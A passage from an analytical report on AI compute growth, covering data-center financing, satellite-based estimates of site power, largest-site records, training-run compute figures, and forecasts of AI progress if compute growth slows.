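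The main weakness of this financing is its dependence on guarantors. Nvidia wrote that many AI clouds and model makers are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support." If lenders lost confidence in the labs, they would have reason to doubt the guarantors too, since Nvidia and Broadcom depend on the same spending. Nvidia's guarantees could reach $108.5 billion, almost twice the cash and marketable debt it held in July, though they take effect in phases and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

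The largest cloud companies have also taken on more spending than they can pay for from current income. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Ruppel (2026), in *Digital Power Digest*, put the big cloud companies' off-balance-sheet AI commitments at $3 trillion and described a growing reliance on debt, leases and guarantees. TSMC, by contrast, earned about NT$920 billion in cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026 and invested NT$443 billion. It could afford to expand faster, but it kept its 2026 capital budget unchanged while raising its sales forecast, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. Analysts expect a budget of about $75 billion in 2027.

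Investors became more doubtful about AI spending in autumn 2026. When technology shares plunged on November 5, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported worries about financing and returns. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia still forecast 12% more revenue for its next quarter. The forecast is weak evidence of whether lenders have become more cautious, because those sales come from earlier orders. A loss of confidence would first affect projects without signed financing, so the effect on compute would mostly appear in 2028 or later.

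### Supply shocks in 2026

Conflict in the Middle East threatened the supply of materials for chipmaking, but there is no documented loss of AI chip output. In April, TSMC warned that prices of chemicals and gases might rise and said it could not yet quantify the effect on profit, according to Futunn. It then raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from over 30% to slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October. Rising prices can offset the effect of a small loss of output on revenue, but TSMC would have been unlikely to raise its forecasts if production had been seriously interrupted.

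The memory shortage had clearer effects, mostly outside AI. TSMC reported that higher component prices were hurting consumer electronics while AI demand stayed strong. Shilov reported that Nvidia's costs also rose and that it revised its pricing for the year to January 2028 in response. So far, AI buyers have dealt with the shortage by paying more, and much of its impact has fallen on makers of cheaper devices.

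## Satellite images and permits: how fast sites and power arrive

Outsiders can observe data centers better than any other part of the supply chain. A supply contract can stay secret for years, but a company can't easily hide a campus that draws as much electricity as a city. Satellite images and permits let outsiders track construction without relying on anyone's announcements.

### Estimating power from above

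Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers confirm that a large building is an AI data center. They look for cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. The researchers need commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters to count the fans on a cooling unit.

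Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on the number and size of its fans. It then estimates IT power, the power that the computers alone draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

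The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The method also worked well at Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis. In September 2025, Epoch counted 121 chillers there, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later put the first group of chips at 210 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

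The errors can be much larger than this. Cooling units can run at different speeds, so a site's true cooling capacity may be twice the estimate or half of it. So far, Epoch's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of figures from other evidence, but that range understates the error because Epoch used the same figures to adjust the model. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another is a worse problem. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

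Permits can describe parts of a site that satellite images don't show yet. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often lists every generator and sometimes includes blueprints. The generators' total capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install too little backup to cover their peak.

Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power. Epoch seldom knows which chips a site contains, so it infers them from what the owner bought about three months earlier. It often doesn't know which lab uses a site either. Its database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch has not published detailed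 instructions for analyzing the images, which governments would need to use the images for verification.

### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing, the start of operation in the first building, and the point when the whole site can draw 1 gigawatt. That gigawatt is total facility power, which includes cooling and other losses and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt.

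The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Land clearing began in late February 2025 and the site passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026, so it took 14 to 16 months, which is still extremely fast.

Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. Workers need this time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power isn't in place by then, Epoch waits for evidence that it is before counting the building as operational.

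Two sites are taking far longer than the default 150 days to go from a finished roof to operation. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer QTS finished the first building's roof by late October 2025, so the default lag would have had it operating by late March 2026. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* still didn't list the building as operational in October 2026 and now projects that it will open at the end of December, 14 months after the roof was finished. At Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, the first two roofs were complete by April 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the site won't begin operating until the end of 2028, when a utility expects to finish the first gas plants. That would be four years after land clearing began, which is longer than Epoch's original range.

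In November 2025, Epoch named five sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt of total power in 2026. The table compares the forecast dates with Epoch's later estimates to give a rough idea of how much such dates slip. It uses Epoch's usual ratios to convert IT power to total power (calculation).

| Site | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
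| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2026 | By June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 0.8 gigawatts in late 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | About 0.8 gigawatts in late 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five sites were late, and the three that reached their forecast power took two to four months longer than predicted. Some of the delay may reflect revised power estimates rather than slow construction, especially at the two sites still below their forecast power. But if the errors were random, at least one site would probably have been early. A rival or government that relies on these forecasts should treat the dates as optimistic by several months.

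### The record for the largest site

Epoch AI also tracks which site had the most computing capacity at each point since August 2024. The trend column comes from a line fitted to the same data.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 | 93,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
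| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | 590,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 630,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 790,000 |

The seven-month doubling time amounts to growth of 3.3 times a year, but this rate is uncertain. When Epoch randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most estimates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. No new record was more than twice the previous one, because large sites open building by building.

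Most of this growth came from more electricity. The record for IT power grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling about every ten months, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, the added power accounts for about 70% of the growth in computing capacity, and chips that do more computing per watt account for the rest (calculation).

### The plateau that Epoch forecast in June 2026

In June 2026, Epoch expected the record to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July and then to stay near that level for over a year. The next much larger site would be Goodnight, a Google project in Texas, reaching 2.0 million in October 2027. Cedar Rapids would follow with 3.5 million in November and Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028.

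The forecast was 49% below the trend for October 2027, 22% below it for mid-November and 29% below it for January 2028 (calculation). Just before Goodnight opened, the gap would have been 72%. Epoch described this as a pause followed by a return to the trend.

The forecast already looks wrong, both about when the slowdown begins and about how soon it ends.

| Date | Largest site, June 2026 forecast | Largest site, latest figures | Trend |
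|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 1.4–1.5 million |
| Late February 2027 | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 1.8 million (Colossus 2) | 1.9 million |
| October 2027 | 2.0 million (Goodnight) | 2.0 million (Goodnight) | 3.9 million |
| Mid-November 2027 | 3.5 million (Cedar Rapids) | 2.3 million (Cedar Rapids) | 4.5 million |
| January 2028 | 3.7 million (Hyperion) | 2.3 million (Cedar Rapids) | 5.2 million |
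| May 2028 | Outside its range | 4.5 million (Fairwater Wisconsin) | About 8 million (calculation) |

The record kept growing in late 2026 because xAI expanded Colossus 2. Epoch AI now puts the site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly on the trend. The June forecast didn't include this expansion, although the roof of a third building was half finished that month. Epoch adds a planned project only when construction has started and completion looks likely, so its forecasts tend to miss quick additions to existing sites. A lab that already has land, power and permits can therefore grow with less warning than a new site would give.

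The outlook for late 2027 has worsened. The largest site on Epoch's list in January 2028 would be 57% below the trend, twice the gap in the June forecast. Even growth of 2.3 times a year, the low end of Epoch's range, would give about 2.9 million by then (calculation). The gap would narrow to 44% in May 2028, when Microsoft is due to complete its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. That date is from July 2026 and could slip too. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, might add 4.2 million at the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

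Cedar Rapids and Hyperion fell back for different reasons. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents but left the site's projected power unchanged (*AI data centers updates*). Epoch had expected Rubin chips throughout, but now expects the buildings due in December 2026 to hold Blackwell B300s. Those buildings would have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 2,500 in the ones due eleven months later (calculation). A company that finishes a building just before a new chip generation becomes plentiful can therefore get less than half the compute for the same power, at least until it replaces the chips.

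Hyperion's delay comes from its electricity supply. Epoch now projects 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million at the end of 2029, so the site would end up larger than in the June forecast, but much later.

Other site forecasts have also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would reach 3.3 gigawatts of total power by late 2027, but warned that this estimate was more speculative than most. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the final IT power at 2.26 gigawatts, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total (calculation), and had moved completion to the second quarter of 2028.

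Some apparent confirmations are weak evidence. New Carlisle's latest increase entered the database on October 19, 2026, the date Epoch had projected in September. Abilene passed a million H100-equivalents on November 1, the date projected in June. Epoch generates its list of changes automatically, so these entries may be earlier projections whose dates had arrived, rather than new observations. Colossus 2's latest increase didn't fall on a projected date, so it is more likely to reflect new evidence.

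### Power and computing capacity give different rankings

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824. New Carlisle was third by computing capacity. Colossus 2 has since taken the lead on both measures.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt (calculation) |
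|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle's Trainium chips provide about a third less computing capacity per megawatt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia provides even less, about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Power alone is therefore a poor measure of who is ahead, though it is easier to observe than computing capacity.

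All five sites now match or exceed the record from May 2026. This matters more for competition than the record itself, since labs can train across several sites. Any lab's total compute could keep growing even if the size of the largest site levelled off. In December 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch's database had a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, about 13 times that of Colossus 2.

Owning the largest site doesn't guarantee a lead either. xAI built fastest, but since June 2026 it has sold a competitor, Anthropic, access to part of Colossus 2 under a cloud agreement. Anthropic also uses New Carlisle.

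### Where the electricity comes from

A site can connect to the grid, generate its own power, wait for a utility to build new plants, or combine these. Even sites that start with their own power nearly always connect to the grid later, so they also need a substation with transformers. The completion dates of buildings and plants show the total wait at several sites.

| Site | Source of power | Time to first power |
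|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Mobile gas turbines and batteries | Under 8 months after land clearing began |
| Cedar Rapids, first phase | Grid, with a request for 616 megawatts | About 23 months, if operation starts at the end of 2026 |
| Goodnight | Grid for four buildings, on-site gas for two | First phase expected in 2027; permit application for the gas plant in January 2026 |
| Hyperion | New gas plants built by a utility | About 4 years for the first plants, 5 for the last |

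**On-site gas turbines** have been the fastest way to get power. xAI saved construction time by starting with an existing building in Memphis, and it put its turbines just across the border in Mississippi. Epoch suspects xAI chose that location to get faster approval. Several turbines were in place by early September 2025, and they appeared to be connected by mid-October.

The speed brought legal risk. In April 2026, the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI, alleging that it ran turbines without permits. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines, but Mississippi's environmental regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The NAACP then asked for an emergency injunction, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. A court order could therefore have stopped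 what soon became the world's largest AI site.

Batteries can cover short interruptions and sudden changes in a data center's demand, but they don't generate electricity. The first batteries at Colossus 2 were in place within about six months of land clearing. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* estimates that the plans for Goodnight include about 1 gigawatt of battery storage, alongside 933 megawatts of gas generation, 265 megawatts of wind power and 519 megawatts of backup diesel.

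**A grid connection** can be combined with other sources so that some buildings open first. Four of Goodnight's buildings will use the grid, while the other two will have no grid connection and will run on the gas plant. Abilene already uses a mix of on-site gas and grid power, which includes local wind.

**New utility plants** are the slowest of these routes but can supply the most power. Entergy Louisiana expects to have two gas plants with a combined capacity of 1,508 megawatts running next to Hyperion by the end of 2028, and a third nearby in 2029. Epoch assumes that Meta will wait for these plants to open the data center, but Meta could open some buildings earlier if it found temporary power.

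### Is power the limit, or can money solve it?

Hyperion is the best evidence that power is the tighter limit. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, had completed three buildings there by September 2026, and most of the others were well advanced. Epoch expects the site to eventually cost $78 billion. But a larger construction budget wouldn't speed up a gas plant that is already on the utility's schedule.

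Colossus 2 is the best evidence against the view that sites and power limit sudden jumps. In under 16 months, xAI went from cleared land to 946 megawatts of IT power by paying for turbines, batteries and extra cooling instead of waiting for grid power.

Spending heavily to open a data center sooner makes financial sense. Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a gigawatt provides about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If each rents for $2 to $4 an hour, a fully used site would bring in $21 billion to $42 billion a year. Spending another $12 billion on construction would therefore pay for itself if the site opened about three to seven months sooner, before counting operating costs (calculation).

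So money can shorten the wait for a particular site, at least up to about a gigawatt. It is less clear that money would help if many companies wanted turbines at the same time, because a high bid may only move one buyer ahead of another, as with short-term chip rental. The permits and lawsuits in Mississippi also create risks that a company can't remove just by spending more.

Forecasts of power records are consistent with a slowdown but don't establish one. In September 2026, Epoch found that the three record sites it expected in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend predicted. When it fitted separate lines to past and projected records, growth fell from 2.3 times a year to 1.5 times. But the past trend rests on only six records, and in some of Epoch's simulations a slower rate also fits the projected sites. Hyperion, one of the three sites, has since been delayed, which makes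 a slowdown somewhat more likely.

### Local opposition and changed plans

On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centers won nearly all the local ballot measures about them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that proposed various limits on construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

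These votes probably won't change the largest sites of 2027 much, because companies are already building them. The votes are more likely to affect projects that haven't started. Given the construction times above, a project that loses its site in late 2026 might otherwise have opened in 2028 or 2029, so most of the effect on compute would appear then. Companies can move to friendlier towns, but they lose time if they have to start again with permits and a grid connection.

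Companies also delay or abandon projects themselves. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took a 900-megawatt project next to the original site, so OpenAI's withdrawal did not leave the location empty.

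## The record of training runs: did scale and capability jump with the hardware?

Finding out whether new hardware led to larger models requires comparing training runs. Construction records aren't enough, because a lab can use a new data center to run experiments or serve users rather than to train one large model.

The table lists training runs of known or estimated size and each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Most of the data comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Inflection and Meta disclosed the figures for their own models.

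| Model | Release | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A100 (rumored) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 5,000 H100s | About 10²⁵ | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Not disclosed | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | H800, the H100's version for China | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
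| Grok-3 | February 2025 | H100s at Colossus | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Not disclosed | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | H100s and H200s at Colossus | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not disclosed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | H800 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Not disclosed by model | Under 10²⁶ | |

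These figures vary in reliability. DeepSeek published the size of the model behind R1 and the amount of training data, so anyone can calculate its training compute. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rests on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. GPT-5's could be from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch says only that each run very likely exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

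The table leaves out GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus because Epoch inferred their compute from their benchmark scores. Using them to test whether compute predicts scores would be circular.

### A steady average with an uneven record

In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. If the factor was 4.5 and splits in the proportions Epoch estimated, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, the length of training runs by 1.6 and the speed of chips by 1.5 (calculation). Over the two years between Nvidia's architectures, total compute would grow by a factor of about 20, of which faster chips would contribute a factor of about 2.3.

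The H100 didn't bring an immediate jump in training compute. Inflection-2, the first frontier model whose developer disclosed using H100s, took about half as much compute as GPT-4 had on A100s. Llama 3.1 405B took 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. The first known run on a much larger scale, Grok-3, took about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came two and a half years after Nvidia first shipped the H100.

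Grok-3 is the clearest jump in the series, and faster chips account for less than half of it. Suppose it used the 100,000 H100s that Colossus had in September 2024. That is 4.4 times as many chips as in the GPT-4 example, and each is 3.3 times as fast. The remaining factor of 1.5 would come from a longer run, higher utilization or lower precision. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounts for 48% of the jump and their speed for 39% (calculation). xAI could make this jump when it did because it had a building and power for 100,000 chips.

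The record for training compute grew about fivefold a year between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok-3, close to the long-run trend, but nearly all of the known growth came at the end of that period. Some of it may have come earlier, in Google's largest Gemini runs, for which Google has not published figures.

No public evidence shows the trend continuing since then. Grok 4's estimated compute is barely higher than Grok 3's, partly because Epoch assumed both models had the same pretraining. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4 would have produced a run of 4 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026 (calculation). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is about a quarter of the low end of the trend, and it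 now looks too high for most of Anthropic's models. A lab may have a much larger undisclosed run, but it is no longer safe to assume the old growth rate.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the models had used far less than 10²⁶. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN.

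In his reply to backslashN, Nesov suspected that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were exceptions that had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. He considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first Fable model.

The growth rate depends on these exceptions. A Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026 would have used 3.7 times as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two years earlier, so compute would have grown less than twofold a year. If Fable used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grew about 3.3 times a year (calculation). Both rates are below the long-run trend and below You's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year. Epoch had expected labs to keep training compute growing fivefold a year by using a larger share of their chips for each run. At Anthropic, the share used for a typical final run seems to have fallen instead.

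Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure also supports Anthropic's position, held since June, that regulation should cover smaller runs, although such rules would affect Anthropic more than most developers.

### Why cluster size is a poor estimate of run size

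By the standard formula, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. Colossus 2 has 46 times that capacity. If engineers could use the whole site efficiently, it would finish the run in two days (calculation). An analyst who saw the site from above and assumed a three-month run on all its chips would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of 46.

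Estimates based on cluster size are therefore upper limits, and errors in the analyst's other assumptions multiply. For Anthropic's Opus 4 models, Nesov first assumed the equivalent of 50,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, he assumed 25,000 running 16-bit. Each change halved the estimate, which fell from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even when a developer discloses the chips and hours, a wrong assumption about utilization can cause a large error in estimates of training compute. DeepSeek reported 2.7 million H800-hours for the model behind R1. Epoch compared this with the compute implied by the model's size and training data and found that utilization was about 22%. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 1.8.

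A developer with 2026's methods could have got the training compute for many of that year's models from older chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 107,000 A100s for three months, less than half of the 226,000 that Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2022 (calculation). Nobody built an A100 cluster of that size, and serving a large model quickly on such old chips would have been difficult.

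### Why compute still matters

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that labs need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but that the total used in a single run is no longer a good measure of capability. Kaplan also thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its internal research.

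The two claims are compatible if compute improves models mainly by improving the methods used to train them. Researchers have to test an idea before they know whether it works, and more chips let them run more tests at once. OpenAI already followed this pattern in 2024, when it spent well under half of its research and training budget on final runs.

In a race, a lab has to wait to start a large final run until it has enough of the new generation's chips in place, but it can use each rack for experiments as soon as that rack is running. If most of the benefit comes through experiments, capability should rise gradually as chips arrive, and outsiders will have no single large run to look for.

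Outsiders can't check how much of Claude's improvement came from better methods. Anthropic did not say which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

### Did larger runs produce better models?

In the table, a model's release date predicts its score much better than its training compute does. Kimi K2 Thinking, released two years and eight months after GPT-4, scored 19 points higher with a fifth of the compute. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok-3 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

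Some of these comparisons are unfair to the larger run. R1 is a *reasoning model*, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, but the version of Grok-3 in the data is not. Reasoning uses extra compute for each answer, which isn't counted in training compute. Several scores also have uncertainties of four or five points, enough to reverse the order of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

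OpenAI's models provide a cleaner comparison, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, according to OpenAI data reported by 机器之心. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, yet scored only 137. Reinforcement learning therefore added more than the larger pretraining run did, though it also takes compute.

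Large differences in training compute didn't give labs large leads either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models on one capability scale by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four or five months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. The ten included models from xAI and OpenAI whose estimated training compute differed about eightfold.

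### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI also checked whether progress had changed speed. It took the highest ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, which left 17 record-setting models out of 149, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit put the break at April 8, 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it.

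| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6–11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13–18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The evidence for a break in the trend is fairly good but not conclusive. When Epoch resampled the data, the test favored two lines over one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily it penalized the more complicated model. Epoch didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that steepens steadily without a break. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, a separate measure, began growing 40% faster around October 2024.

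No chip launch matches these dates. The H100 had been shipping for a year and a half by April 2024, and Blackwell arrived at the end of that year. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning, which may explain it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, just after the interval ends. This mismatch only slightly weakens the explanation, because a fitted trend line that rises to meet later high scores can start bending before the first of them.

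Hardware could still have played a part. By July 2024, within the interval, H100s provided more than half of the installed performance in leading supercomputers. Plentiful H100s also made the text generation in reinforcement learning cheaper. The main evidence against a purely hardware explanation is the rise from GPT-4o to o1, most of which came from a new training method.

Progress seems to have sped up again in 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in autumn 2026, a rise of more than 20 points a year (calculation). Blackwell racks and large numbers of TPUs came into use during the same period. They may have helped by allowing more experiments and larger models, and Fable 5.2 may be one of the larger runs. The timing is consistent with hardware having contributed, but it can't show how much.

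### What would happen if compute slowed

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that nearly all progress ultimately depends on compute. They measured capability by *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes humans when an AI can complete it with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

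Their model starts with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage, γ, so

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Algorithms improve through experiments, and better ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Let λ be the strength of the first effect and β the strength of the second. Over time the two effects balance, which gives

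growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would also halve the time horizon's growth.

Slower compute growth delays distant goals more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025. A working month of 167 hours is about five doublings away, which would take three years at the old pace and six if compute grew half as fast (calculation). Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. They project that a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

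A test of one part of the forecasting model used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that each include several sizes built with nearly the same methods. Larger models had longer time horizons, with a similar slope in both families. After an adjustment for the balance between model size and data, a single slope explained 95% of the remaining variation. This supports the link between training compute and capability when methods are fixed. The forecasts also assume that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which this test didn't examine.

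Anthropic's disclosure is also compatible with the model. If final runs stop growing but experiments keep expanding, algorithms still improve and the time horizon still lengthens. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If training compute stayed flat instead of growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, the time horizon would grow about 45% as fast as before (calculation).

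### Do better algorithms require more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues left researchers' labor out of their main model, so it excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms without additional chips. If AI can do much of the research, a shortage of chips would delay progress less than they predicted.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines the assumption more directly by estimating the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which supports the idea that discovery is becoming more compute-intensive. But Barnett found that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The labs' compute also grew faster than this requirement, so each lab could run more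 such experiments over time.

Some methods greatly improve training efficiency only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixtures of experts make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a lab acquires the chips for the larger run and switches methods, a statistician might credit the whole fourfold gain to algorithms, although the lab couldn't have achieved it without the hardware. Davidson expects this error to be small if labs measure progress every few months, because training compute changes little in that time.

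Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ because they measure different things. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a Redwood Research post, estimated overall progress at about 4.5 times a year and progress in pretraining loss alone at somewhat under 3 times. The difference comes from reinforcement learning and better data, which can improve a model's work more than its text predictions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated about 6 times a year from benchmark scores, which reflect those gains.

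The delay between slower compute growth and slower progress is just as uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues expected algorithmic progress to adjust within months, while Redwood Research suggested a lag of perhaps two or three years. That difference could matter more to a government that restricts chips, or a lab that loses a delivery, than the eventual size of the slowdown.

### Research speed at Anthropic

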